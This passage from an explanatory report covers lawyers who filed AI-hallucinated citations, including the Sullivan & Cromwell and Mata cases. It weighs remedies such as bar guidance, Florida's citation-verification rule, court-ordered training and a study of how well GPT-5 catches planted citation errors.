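The firm had already issued a warning and a policy but promised firm-wide training only afterwards, so the case doesn't show whether training works. It also doesn't show that the policy was useless, because sanctions orders leave out lawyers who read the warning and obeyed it. Outside lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 other filings connected to the same lawyers and found no more invented ones.

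Sullivan & Cromwell, a prominent Wall Street firm, had training requirements when it filed a motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy case. It told the judge this in a letter of 18 April 2026, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, and said its policies had not been followed. According to PYMNTS, a second internal review also missed the errors, which the opposing lawyers found. This is the firm's own account rather than a court's finding, and a training requirement doesn't show that these lawyers learned much from the training.

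Even a personal warning can fail to stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court punished in April 2026. After learning that he had cited an invented case, he promised in a filing not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

### Remedies

Bar associations mostly tell lawyers to be careful. The Star's *AI 'hallucinations' created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) notes that the American Bar Association has urged caution in writing prompts and using the results. California's State Bar expects lawyers to understand what their tools can and cannot do. There is little evidence on whether this guidance changes what lawyers file. In an experiment described by Scientific American, students checked ChatGPT's summaries of sources more often after a warning about them, but a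 similar warning about maths had no significant effect. Warning lawyers specifically about invented citations may therefore work better than general advice to be careful.

Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. This makes the duty explicit, but a certificate helps only if somebody checks the citations before signing it. Federal lawyers already vouch for most of their filings by signing them, and LoDuca swore to his without reading any of the cases it cited.

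Courts can also order lawyers to take a course. Castel decided against this in *Mata* because the firm had already arranged compulsory teaching on AI, so more would be "redundant". He thought the lawyers were unlikely to reoffend, partly because of this teaching but also because of their remorse, the publicity and their clean records. Training experiments with a comparison group could show whether a course would have prevented the first filing, but the existing ones did not test lawyers.

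Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal to make people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. When the lawyers in *Mata* had to provide copies, they filed more invented text, though the incomplete excerpts also made the fraud easier to see. Another proposal would have courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give better data on how often courts impose them but would still miss the filings nobody catches.

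Butler Snow chose a more direct remedy, telling the court that before filing it would check that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. This check would have caught Reeves's citations even though he had ignored the policy, provided the reviewer didn't defer to a partner as Cranford had.

Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs written before chatbots were common, then had GPT-5 look for the errors with access to legal databases and the web.

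| Type of error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| **Case doesn't exist** | 100% |
| **Citation leads to a different case** | 97.1% |
| **Real case misrepresented** | 84.0% |
| **Quotation altered** | 82.6% |
| **Wrong page number** | 18.2% |

The software would have flagged *Varghese* immediately. It is less reliable on the subtler errors that now worry the appeals court. It misses about one in six misrepresented cases. These figures also exclude false alarms, which matter if a busy clerk has to investigate every one.

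The software did poorly on page numbers because free public databases often leave out the official ones, so it had nothing to compare them with. Liu and colleagues want courts to make the official versions free, which would also help people without a lawyer check a chatbot's citations.
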